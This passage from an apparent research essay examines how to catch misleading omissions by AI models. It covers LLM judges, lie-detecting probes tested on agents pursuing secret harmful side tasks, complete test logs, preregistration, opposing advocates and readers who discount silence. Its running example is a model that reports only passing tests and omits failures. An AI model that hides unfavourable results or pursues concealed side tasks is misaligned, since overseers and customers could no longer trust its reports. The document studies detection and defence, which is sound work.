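Leaving out intent makes sense, because a transcript rarely reveals it. But someone still has to decide when an omission becomes misleading, and judges differ. Three language models applied the same ten criteria, including one for misleading omission, to the same 120 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 80% of them compliant, GPT-5.5 82% and Grok 4.3 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had similar totals, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them judged noncompliant, they agreed on only ten.

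*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts an answer as deceptive only if there is a clear attempt to mislead. Its instructions to judges exclude benign omissions. Under this standard, the sales report would count as deceptive only if there were evidence that the model left out the failures on purpose.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) exclude misleading truths. They train probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect statements the model believes are false. This avoids difficult arguments about intent, and the probes work well. In one test on agents with a secret harmful side task, a probe had a 98.7% chance of scoring a randomly chosen step towards that task as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent step. But the sales report contains nothing the model believes is false, so even a perfect probe would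 not flag it.

A follow-up question might help detect omissions. Like omissions, actions aren't true or false, so Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in the answer "No", and check whether the probe reacts as it does to a lie. Someone could ask the model that wrote the sales report whether any tests had failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't try this with omissions, and it would require knowing what to ask. In their longer tests, general questions caused too many false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

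### Accounting for every test

A checker can catch an omission if it has a complete list of what the writer should have included. If the laboratory's software numbers each test before the test starts, a program can compare the ten numbers in the log with the five in the report, detect the omission as easily as a missing source, and reject the report.

The model must not be able to edit the list or run tests without recording them there. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) applies this idea to automated research systems, requiring them to log every trial so that an auditor can see whether a system tried several methods on the test data and reported only the best. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* points out that such logs give AI agents an advantage over human researchers, who seldom record the analyses they abandon.

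Getting agents to supply the records themselves is harder. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on problems from 15 research papers and required files such as a plan written before the experiments and a record of attempted work. These files were inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions. It's therefore safer for the surrounding software to write the log, as with the signed receipts Basu proposed for tool calls.

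With a full log, a program can also calculate the conclusion directly. It would count five passes and five failures and report a 0.6% probability of safety, and the model could not choose among the results.

Documents are harder, because "accounting for" a clause can mean many things. The chatbot that left out part of the carrier's clause 5 still mentioned the clause. Requiring an entry for every condition and exception would prevent this, but nobody would read the resulting report on a 200-page document. Somebody has to decide which conditions matter to this customer, because a list of conditions doesn't show that.

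A complete summary can also be unbalanced, as the insurance summaries show. A simple instruction helps. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, the shift in wording fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reporting what isn't there

In Dye's model, a seller's silence can mean either that she has no information to disclose or that she is hiding something. A reporting rule can separate the two cases by requiring the language model to state, for each question on a checklist, what it found, that it searched and found nothing, or that it didn't look. A customer who reads "exceptions for islands: not checked" then knows to ask about them.

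To enforce this rule, the checker needs the checklist and a record of the searches. It can confirm that a search returned nothing, but not that the search was sensible. The checklist also has to include the right questions. If nobody added a question about islands, the chatbot can complete every line and still omit the exception.

For experiments, the checklist can be a plan that the researcher registers before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices the plan should fix, including the model version, the number of runs, when to retry a failed response and which runs to exclude. A program can compare the final report with the plan if it has reliable evidence that the plan came first.

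### Opposing advocates

Another remedy is to let an opponent point out relevant facts that were left out. One model argues that the product is safe, another argues that it is unsafe, and both can read the laboratory's records. The second model has a strong incentive to cite the five failures, and a reader of both arguments then has all ten results. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that this kind of competition can lead even an unsophisticated reader to the right decision if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed and both have the evidence.

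This remedy demands less of the checker than the others do, but more of the advocates. The checker needs no list of what matters and only has to confirm that each advocate's claims have sources. The second advocate needs full access to the records and enough skill to find what the first left out. Two copies of the same model may well overlook the same clause, and two companies that sell the same kind of product may both prefer not to mention its dangers.

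Adding more reviewers is a poor substitute for having one argue against the rumour. When Hu and colleagues let five agents vote on the rumours, the majority still accepted 60% to 75%, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that saw the original posts and all five agents' reports accepted 58% to 70%. Neither the agents nor the judge had been assigned to argue against the rumours.

### Readers who discount silence

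Readers can also correct for selection themselves, but they need to know roughly how much evidence exists. Suppose the reader of the sales report knows that the manufacturer publishes only passes, and thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to have run five tests or ten. The probability of exactly five passes is as follows.

| Tests run | If the product is safe | If the product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
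| five | 0.590 | 0.031 |
| ten | 0.001 | 0.246 |
| average of the two | 0.296 | 0.139 |

The odds of safety are 0.296 to 0.139, so she should put the probability at about 68%. This is reasonable given what she knows, but it is far too high if there were ten tests and too low if there were only five. In the five-test case, an honest manufacturer whose product passed every test gets much less credit than it deserves. It could raise the reader's confidence to 95% by proving that it ran no other tests, so it has a good reason to keep a complete log.
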